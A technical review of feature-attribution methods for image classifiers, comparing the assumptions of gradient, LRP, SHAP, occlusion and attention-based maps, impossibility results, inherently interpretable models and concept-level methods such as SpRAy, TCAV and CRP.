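Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. The second condition matters because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly describe the alteration. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the conditions, and the team preferred black partly because it may show edges more cleanly.

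The choice of baseline determines which change in the score an attribution explains. Take f = a × b with both inputs equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives a nothing and b the whole score of 1, because only b has changed. Both results are correct, but the first divides up the effect of adding both inputs, while the second shows the effect of adding b when a is already there.

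One way to avoid relying on a single colour is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients draws them from the training images:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

A black object can then get credit, because most training images aren't black in the same place. But the map compares the picture with typical photographs instead of with an absence of evidence. Other baselines include the average training image, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet, and a heavily blurred copy of the picture.

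The attribution also depends on the path. In the same example, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising a first and then b gives all the credit to b, and the opposite order gives it all to a. Every path satisfies completeness, so checking the total can't show which split is best. Guided Integrated Gradients uses a path that depends on the network's gradients, and Blur Integrated Gradients gradually sharpens a blurred image. Sarpong and Commey argue that anyone who publishes a map should state these choices. Checking whether the conclusion holds with a different baseline would also be sensible.

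### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing the score among the pixels one layer at a time. The method, LRP, starts with the score as the output's "relevance" and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer:

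Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l + 1) = f(x)

The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to it. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and a weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

For example, if a neuron with relevance 8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from its two inputs, those inputs get relevance 6 and 2. In a linear model, the rule reduces to weight times input, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a generalisation of this case to nonlinear models.

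The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9 and a relevance of 1, the inputs get 30 and −29. The ε-rule therefore adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum of the contributions. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in the final layer of its tissue classifiers. In this example, that would give more reasonable values of about 2.7 and −2.6, but they sum to only 0.09 instead of 1, so most of the relevance that the rule should conserve would be lost.

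That paper uses another rule for the convolutional layers, and such mixtures are common. Sarpong and Commey report that a mixture tends to be more faithful in experiments than any single rule, but the map then partly reflects the choice of rules. Without a mixture, LRP may add little. Ancona and colleagues showed that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases, if ε is negligible. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives the same map in such a network, because the gradient is constant along the path.

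Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP violates implementation invariance. They compare two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))

g = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

For every a and b, f and g have the same output, which is 1 at a = 3 and b = 1. At that point, if constants get no share of the relevance, the basic LRP rule assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in f, but 2 to a and −1 to b in g. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in both. This counterexample shows that LRP's standard rules are not implementation-invariant in general, although Sarpong and Commey's survey lists them as such.

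How much this matters depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to know how the output depends on the pixels should prefer a method that treats f and g alike. If the aim is to learn how a particular network reached its output, different maps for f and g are less of a problem, since the two networks subtract the 1 at different points. But a user would still need a reason to think that LRP's rules track this difference correctly, and conservation alone doesn't provide one. DeepLIFT, a related method, propagates differences from a baseline instead of activations. Unlike LRP's ε-rule, it gives x full credit in the saturation example, but it also violates implementation invariance.

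### Coalitions and masks

SHAP applies the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the coalition S are present. The score of feature i, out of d features, is:

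φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition without i. It equals the average change in the output from adding i, taken over all orders in which the features can be added to an empty image. For a given v, this is the only division that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity.

Integrated Gradients has a similar justification, but it can disagree with SHAP. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to a, because a is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. SHAP gives each input 1/2, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

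An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ values of v, which is infeasible for more than about 20 features, so software samples coalitions instead. It is harder to decide what counts as an absent pixel. Suppose two pixels always match in real images and the network uses only the second. If software fills in missing pixels independently of the visible ones, the first pixel gets no credit. This is faithful to the network, but it relies on images that never occur. If software instead predicts the missing pixels from the visible ones, each pixel gets half the credit, although the network ignores the first. The first option seems better for checking what a network uses, despite the unrealistic images.

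Occlusion is more direct. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image to find out which parts of the scene mattered for the classification. The score of a patch is f(x) − f(x with the patch covered). No theory is necessary to justify this number, because it reports what the network did. But it describes the removal of one patch while everything else stays visible, which can be misleading when patches interact. Suppose two patches a and b both have the value 1, and covering a patch sets it to 0:

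| | Occlusion scores for a and b | SHAP scores for a and b |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs both patches (a × b) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Either patch is enough (the larger of a and b) | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Occlusion misses both patches when either is enough for the prediction. This could easily happen with a network like Zech and colleagues' hospital detector, for which dozens of regions were each sufficient. SHAP finds both patches, but its scores are the same in both rows, so a user can't tell from them whether covering one patch would change the prediction, as they could with occlusion.

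RISE covers many places at once. It applies N random masks to the image and gives each pixel its average score over the masks that leave it visible:

RISEᵢ = (1 / Np) Σₙ f(x with mask n) × mₙᵢ

Here mₙᵢ is 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability that a pixel is visible. Because the masks cover different combinations of patches, RISE can detect patches that substitute for each other. However, its scores don't sum to the output, and a pixel that the network ignores gets roughly the average score over all masks instead of zero. LIME, a related method, fits a linear model to the scores of masked images and uses the model's coefficients as the map. With a particular weighting of the masks, these coefficients are the Shapley values.

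Masking methods don't need access to the network's internals, and their raw measurements are hard to dispute. Their weak point is the choice of what to put in the masked region, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline. A black square may remove evidence, but it also adds four sharp edges that the network might react to. Blurring the region or generating a realistic background avoids some of this, but a generated background may add new evidence.

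### Attention in Vision Transformers

Attention weights are an incomplete attribution map for a Vision Transformer, because they measure how much the classification token draws on each patch but not what it draws. In each attention step, a patch's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by a vector that the network computes from the patch's current state. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their vectors would change the class logit by 0.1 and 2 at full weight. Their contributions are 0.08 and 0.4, so the patch with a quarter of the attention contributes five times as much. The attention map would be the same if the second vector lowered the logit instead of raising it.

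A single layer's attention map also leaves out the mixing between patches in earlier layers. The map doesn't depend on the class either, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has the same map for both classes.

Attention rollout addresses only the mixing between patches. It combines the attention weights of all layers by matrix multiplication:

Rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁, where Â = (A + I) / 2

A is a layer's table of attention weights, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which also passes each vector to the next layer unchanged. In a two-layer example, the classification token attends only to patch 1's position in the last layer. In the first layer, that position attends only to patch 2, and the token attends only to itself. The last layer's attention map highlights patch 1 alone, while rollout gives each patch a quarter of the weight and the token half. Rollout better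 reflects where the information could have come from, but it still ignores what the vectors contain and which class is being explained. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes rollout as empirically motivated, without a theoretical justification.

Gradient-weighted rollout makes attention rollout specific to a class. A common version multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and then combines the layers as in ordinary rollout. Each product estimates how much that connection raised the class score, so connections that do not appear to help the class drop out. The estimate is still local, and setting negative products to zero hides evidence against the class.

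Poolpol and colleagues compared these methods on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of attributed importance and measured the model's average confidence during removal, so a lower score is better. Random order scored 0.512, last-layer attention 0.407, rollout 0.413 and gradient-weighted rollout 0.336. When the team averaged the gradient-weighted maps over all classes, the score rose to 0.409. For this model, gradient weighting helped mostly by making the maps class-specific, and combining the layers without gradients didn't help.

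Relevance propagation is more ambitious because it tries to follow the score through every operation. Transformers make this difficult. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalisation layers rescale each vector by a factor that also depends on it, so LRP's rule for weighted sums doesn't directly apply. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the fully connected blocks between them. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, added rules for the missing operations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient version as:

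R(x) = x × (modified gradient of the score)

AttnLRP can be implemented as gradient times input with a backward pass modified at the nonlinear steps (attention and normalisation). It then takes about as much compute as ordinary gradient times input.

Later work has tried to make LRP more general and complete. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) propagates relevance through the graph of operations that deep learning software already records for computing gradients, so users don't have to adapt LRP to each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions lacked an attribution for position, which transformers represent separately from a patch's content. LRP's rules are still open to dispute, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about disagreements between LRP and the effect of removing one input at a time.

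In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these maps on a model that captions photographs. After they removed the top 30% of pixels, the caption retained 73.5% of its normalised log-likelihood with raw attention, 58.5% with rollout, 52.9% with AttnLRP and 50.3% with their own method. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the direct effect of the patch's vector on the logit, as in the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and ignores indirect effects through later layers. The success of this simple correction suggests that raw attention fails largely because it leaves out the vectors, at least for this model.

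### What each method assumes

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline, path and way of removing features. Otherwise the maps may differ only because the methods measure different things.

| Method | What it needs | Question it answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly? | Small changes are informative about the prediction |
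| Gradient times input | One backward pass | How much does each pixel add, compared with zero? | The network is roughly linear between zero and the image |
| Guided backpropagation | One modified backward pass | Which patterns excite a neuron? | Negative gradients don't matter |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 backward passes and a noise level | Which pixels affect the score on average near this image? | Noisy copies are fair substitutes for the image |
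| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 backward passes and a baseline | How much of the change from the baseline is due to each pixel? | The baseline represents absence, and the straight path divides credit fairly |
| LRP | One backward pass and a rule for each layer | How does the score divide among the pixels, layer by layer? | The rules divide relevance correctly |
| SHAP | Many runs and a way to fill in absent features | What does a feature add on average, over all coalitions? | Outputs on partly filled-in images are meaningful |
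| Occlusion | One run per patch and a fill | What happens if this patch alone disappears? | The network treats the fill as absence |
| RISE | Many runs on random masks and a fill | How high is the score when this pixel is visible? | Random masks are a fair sample of ways to hide evidence |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights from one run | Which patches could have supplied the information? | Attention weights measure the flow of information |
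| Gradient-weighted rollout | Attention weights and one backward pass | Which patches supplied evidence for this class? | Gradients show which connections mattered |
| AttnLRP | One modified backward pass | How does the score divide among the patches? | The rules for attention and normalisation are correct |

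## The case that attribution maps cannot answer the questions put to them

Each attribution method measures something specific, but people who look at a heat map usually want to know what the network would do with a different image, such as whether it would still diagnose pneumonia without the hospital's label in the corner. Some sceptics argue that even perfectly computed attributions can't answer such questions. If they are right, more accurate versions of the same methods won't help.

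### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

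The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly from its current value. A rejected loan applicant asks this to decide whether a higher credit score would help, and an auditor asks it to check whether a model responds to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

Models with a single feature are enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is x = 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Each model below is linear between the values shown and keeps the same slope just beyond 1.

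| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |

A is f(t) = t, while B climbs to 1.5 halfway and then falls back to 1. Both get an attribution of 1, yet near x = 1, raising x raises A and lowers B. D also gets 1, although small changes to x there don't affect it. C gets 0, which a user could easily take to mean that the feature doesn't matter, but near x = 1 it behaves exactly like A.

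The theorem extends this to models with many features. The user has two hypotheses, such as "raising this pixel raises the score" and "raising this pixel lowers the score", and chooses between them by applying some rule to the attributions. Specificity is the probability that the rule picks the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when that is true. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. For every possible rule:

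specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always picking the first hypothesis scores 1 + 0 = 1, so no rule based on these attributions beats guessing in the worst case.

The proof needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about. A black baseline meets this condition for a bright pixel.
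- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the image and follow simple piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

In the proof, completeness ties the attribution to the model's output at the baseline, which is far from the image. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore fix any behaviour near the image and adjust the model elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. Linearity extends this from one feature to many. They construct one model for each hypothesis this way, giving both the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attributions must choose between the hypotheses with the same probabilities for both models. If it picks the first with probability q, it picks the second with probability 1 − q, so its probabilities of being correct under each hypothesis can't sum to more than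 1.

The plain gradient avoids this problem because it depends only on the model's behaviour close to the image. In the table, the gradients at x = 1 are 1, −1, 1 and 0, all correct. But the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and removing a watermark is usually a larger change.

### Are trained networks worst cases?

Defenders can reply that nobody trains a network to look like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues partly concede this, noting that most attribution methods describe linear models correctly and that the theorem doesn't rule out that training gives networks some helpful structure.

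They also prove that misleading signs can be common in a very simple family of models. One example is f(t) = at² − t, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, x = 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. Raising x raises the output whenever a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a is above about 2.8, so the sign misleads the user for about 31% of these models. The paper's general result puts this figure above 25%, but that doesn't hold for every baseline its conditions allow, because the figure depends a lot on how far the baseline is from x. With a single baseline of 0.9, it is below 1%.

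Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and sampled 20 test examples. On the images, they tested ten pixels at a time. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the output, to determine whether raising the pixel would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. They then checked how well the attributions predicted these results.

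Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images all five methods were close to guessing.

The image results count against reading a map one pixel at a time, but most people look at regions. The theorem also covers groups of features, which the experiments didn't test. The gradient failed even though it should be reliable for small changes. One possible reason is that a single pixel hardly affects the output of a confident network. With smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the computed output unchanged. The image experiments may therefore show that single pixels are too small a unit to test, rather than that Integrated Gradients and SHAP are especially bad.

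Another reply is that the theorem concerns only one use of a map. Models A and B both gain 1 between the baseline and the input, and the attribution correctly reflects this gain. Integrated Gradients was designed to divide up that gain, not to predict the effect of a nudge. This is true, but it doesn't help users much, since one of the main reasons they make maps is to search for spurious features. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Model C shows why that conclusion doesn't follow.

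They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, a user can change its pixels at random many times and see whether the output ever changes. Suppose the watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output when pixel values change by 5%. If the output never changes faster than the input does, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect such a dependence at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method quickly becomes impractical for larger regions. It does guarantee that detection rate for every model that meets the condition, but a user who doesn't need the guarantee can use a test that takes much less computation, such as DeGrave and colleagues' swap of X-ray markers.

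Chaszczewicz reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the field, arguing that researchers publish explanation methods without guarantees that they will work for the tasks people use them for. Direct queries only work if the user already has a suspicion to test. The theorem doesn't rule out using a map to decide which region to query first, but it gives no reason to expect this to work well.

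### The wrong output to explain

Most maps explain a class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a single logit has no fixed meaning. Software turns logits fᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

If every logit increases by the same amount g(x), a factor of exp(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels, so the probabilities don't change for any image, whatever g is. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and a suitable choice of g can turn it into almost anything.

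Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a network computes the logits 3a for "cat" and a for "dog". Adding 5b − 3a to both gives 5b for "cat" and 5b − 2a for "dog". "Cat" leads "dog" by 2a in both networks, so they make identical predictions for every image, and b never affects those predictions. Yet the gradient map for "cat" highlights only a in the first network and only b in the second. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem when applied to the logit.

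Explaining a different output can largely fix this. The difference between the two logits has a gradient of 2 for a and 0 for b in both networks, and taking the logarithm of the probability also removes g. A map of why the network chose "cat" over "dog" is also closer to what most users want. But Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the gradient of the loss, which depends on the probabilities, is nearly zero for very confident predictions, so noise can dominate it. Adding a ripple too small to matter to the output can also dominate the gradient. For example, a sine wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the output by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 10.

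Like the impossibility theorem, these constructions show what could happen but not whether training produces it. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that training can produce it when designed to. The experimenters added a term to the training objective that pushed the gradients towards an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of each image. Classification accuracy stayed the same, but gradient-based methods performed much worse, and SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became uninterpretable too. Someone who wanted to hide what a network uses could do the same, but it is much less clear that this happens by accident.

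Ordinary networks have gradients that look quite sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because a logit partly measures how typical an image is of its class. The gradient for a cat image would then show which changes would make it look more like a typical cat, not what the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding training terms to some versions that made the logits better or worse at measuring typicality. They then removed the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and checked how much accuracy remained. Maps from the versions whose logits measured typicality better did best, and those from the version whose logits measured it worse did worst. More surprisingly, the better versions' maps also beat the ordinary network's own maps at finding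 pixels that the ordinary network did not need. This suggests that a map can score well on such a test because it reflects information about the images rather than about the network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret models. That seems too strong, because their main objection does not apply to gradients of differences between logits.

### Features that matter to the model but not to the disease

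Even a map that is perfectly faithful to the model can mislead users who want to learn about the world from it. Suppose a lesion's brightness on a scan is the disease signal plus the exposure, and the background's brightness is the exposure alone. The best classifier subtracts the background from the lesion, which leaves the signal. The background has a weight of −1, so a gradient map highlights it, even though the background on its own carries no information about the disease.

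Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, analyses of simple models have shown that the gradient, LRP, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give importance to suppressors. The paper treats this as a defect, but it isn't one for someone auditing the model, because the model does use the background and would fail if someone altered it. A radiologist who took the map to mean "signs of disease are here" would be wrong, though.

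### Rudin's alternative

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for building interpretable models instead, partly because no explanation of an opaque model can be fully faithful. A fully faithful explanation would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. This argument is most convincing against explanations that imitate a whole model with a simpler one, and less so against heat maps, which can describe one step exactly while leaving out the rest. CAM, for example, correctly divides up the final score without describing how the network computed its feature maps.

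Her objection to that kind of omission is stronger. A map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. In her example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in a photograph of a dog look essentially the same. Papers usually print only the map for the correct class, so readers don't notice the similarity. Some methods separate classes better, as Grad-CAM did with the cat and the dog. But even a map unique to "husky" doesn't show whether the network used the shape of the ears or the colour of the fur. *Signal or noise?* describes the same ambiguity in heart recordings, where a highlight on one wave could refer to its height, its shape or its timing.

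One objection to Rudin's proposal is that interpretable models may be less accurate. She calls this trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. Her theoretical argument is that many different models can usually fit a finite dataset with nearly the best possible accuracy. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes an interpretable one, although finding it may be hard. This makes such models plausible but does not show that one exists for any given task. Most of her evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of previous arrests, where simple models often match complex ones. Individual pixels are not meaningful in this way, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in vision.

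Her example for images is a prototype network. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each class. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. She also suggests a rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

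### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, which *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced, apply the idea of built-in explanations to single pixels. An ordinary neuron computes the weighted sum w·x, which can be large either because the weights match the input or because the weights themselves are large. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of its weight vector at 1 and penalises a poor match:

output = (w·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

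The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 2 and the input (3, 4), whose length is 5, a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input and outputs 5. A neuron with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so it outputs only 1.8. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, and a neuron can produce them only if its weights resemble the patterns in its input.

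For a given image x, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. No layer adds a constant, so the pixels' contributions sum to the logit.

*B-cosification* (2024) explains that a ReLU network also reduces exactly to W(x)x plus a constant for each image, but its W(x) is usually hard to read. In a B-cos network, a row of W(x) tends to look like the object. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, built B-cos versions of common networks, and the best exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet, similar to ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 made the maps better at locating objects but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. In the Vision Transformers, the contributions don't quite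 sum to the logit, because each patch's position information also adds to the score.

These maps still don't predict how the network would respond to a different image. In the example with weights (1, 0), the map attributes the neuron's output of 1.8 entirely to the first input. But setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The map describes the calculation exactly, yet it doesn't show that the second input was reducing the output. This is the same problem Bilodeau and colleagues described, and it arises here because W(x) changes with the image.

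### Built-in explanations need testing too

In transformers, attention mixes information between image patches, so the vector that a network uses to score a "beak" may describe the whole bird.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026, *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*) measured this by training simple classifiers to predict a bird's features from the vectors of one body part. With DINOv3, a widely used pretrained transformer, vectors from the wing predicted features of the head almost as well as vectors from the head did. Some of this could be legitimate, because head and wing colours are correlated in many species. The researchers therefore also masked the rest of the bird before the image entered the network. Vectors from the wrong part then predicted much worse, so most of the effect came from the network mixing information between parts.

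Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested several classifiers with built-in explanations, including a transformer version of the prototype network that Rudin recommended. They processed each region identified as evidence in a classifier's explanation without information from the other patches. The table shows accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species.

| Classifier | Original | Regions processed alone | After retraining this way |
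|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (Rudin's example) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

Part of the initial fall in accuracy may be due to the classifiers never having seen isolated regions. PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy with retraining, so its design didn't need the extra information, even though the trained model had relied on it. The result of a second test is harder to attribute to unfamiliar inputs. When the team replaced a region's pixels with a plain colour, these four classifiers still assigned the region 66–84% of its original evidence. A user shown a highlighted beak would therefore be seeing evidence that came mostly from outside the beak.

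Researchers have tried to stop this by restricting the mixing. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed a transformer in which patches never exchange information and only the classification token collects it. The logit is then a sum of patch contributions, but the model loses some accuracy. However, attention weights must sum to 1, so removing one patch still changes the weights of the others.

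IsoPartFormer, a model by Tomczyk and colleagues, divides the object into six parts, processes each one separately, and allows parts to interact only in pairs. Its score is the sum of the terms for the parts and the pairs. On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation between the contribution assigned to a part and the actual effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. Isolating the parts reduced accuracy on the birds from 92.6% to 91.9%.

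This result supports Rudin's view that models can be interpretable with little loss of accuracy, but not every interpretable design does so well. A B-cos transformer averaged 83.2% over the same 11 datasets on which IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3%. The two started from different pretrained networks, and IsoPartFormer's was larger, so design doesn't explain the whole gap. A smaller IsoPartFormer still averaged 93.0%.

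IsoPartFormer's guarantee also has limits. The model divides the bird into parts using features computed from the whole image, and the sum doesn't account for that step. An ordinary transformer processes each part, so if the throat makes a large contribution, the user knows that the evidence came from the throat, but not whether it was the colour, the streaks or the outline.

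## The case for going from highlighted regions to named features

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that when a network identifies a bird, its attribution map almost always highlights the head or upper body, whatever the species. Rudin's objection applies here, because even a perfectly faithful map wouldn't show whether the network used the colour of the head, its shape or the stripe on it. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that a map locates the evidence without identifying it. They and others therefore use attribution to find features that a person can name and then test, such as "red spot".

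### Grouping maps to find strategies

The simplest way to get more out of maps is to compare many of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a method for this called SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis):

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
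3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, a standard method that links similar items and cuts the weakest links.
4. Use a statistic from the clustering to judge how many clearly separate groups there are, then look at examples from each.

SpRAy found four groups among the "horse" maps of an older kind of image classifier, which was not a neural network and was trained on 9,963 photographs. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the remaining two on a photographer's watermark that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cropping out the watermark greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

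A neural network trained for the same task ignored the watermark, but SpRAy revealed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the uniform blue padding the software had added to make the pictures square. The team had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

SpRAy still groups maps by where they are bright, so the watermark produced two groups, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape, although the strategy was the same. A watermark that appeared in a different place each time would probably be harder to find. A person also has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

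### Testing for a concept that a person chooses

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from the concept instead of the map. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures how sensitive a class is to something like "striped":

1. Collect images that show the concept, and some random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
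3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector, v.
4. For each image of the class, calculate how fast the logit rises when the activations move in that direction. This directional derivative is S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations.
5. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which S is positive.

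For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so this image counts towards the score. An image with S = 0.001 would count just as much, so a high score means the effect is consistent but not necessarily large.

Any set of images, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and reject the concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

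Kim et al. (2018) tested TCAV on networks where they could work out roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions then showed how much each network relied on the picture itself. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's TCAV score. People who looked at ordinary attribution maps of such networks did little better than chance at telling whether the picture or the caption mattered more.

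TCAV also helped explain errors in a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that its score for "mild" was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease. However, TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, and nobody would have collected examples of blue padding without already suspecting that it mattered.

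### Following single channels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, doesn't need a list of concepts. It treats each channel of a layer as a possible feature. It adds a mask to the LRP rule that passes relevance from neuron j back to neuron i, with zⱼ as the sum of the contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × mⱼ × Rⱼ

The mask mⱼ is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for the others in that layer. The resulting map shows the part of the score that passed through that channel, and its pixel values sum to the channel's contribution. The maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map, so CRP lets a user look at each channel's share of that map separately.

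CRP shows what a channel responds to by displaying the images in which the channel contributed most to a class. Researchers usually display the images that activate the channel most, but a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. In one network, several channels contributed to the class "safe" by responding to a watermark. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images in which they contributed most showed written characters.

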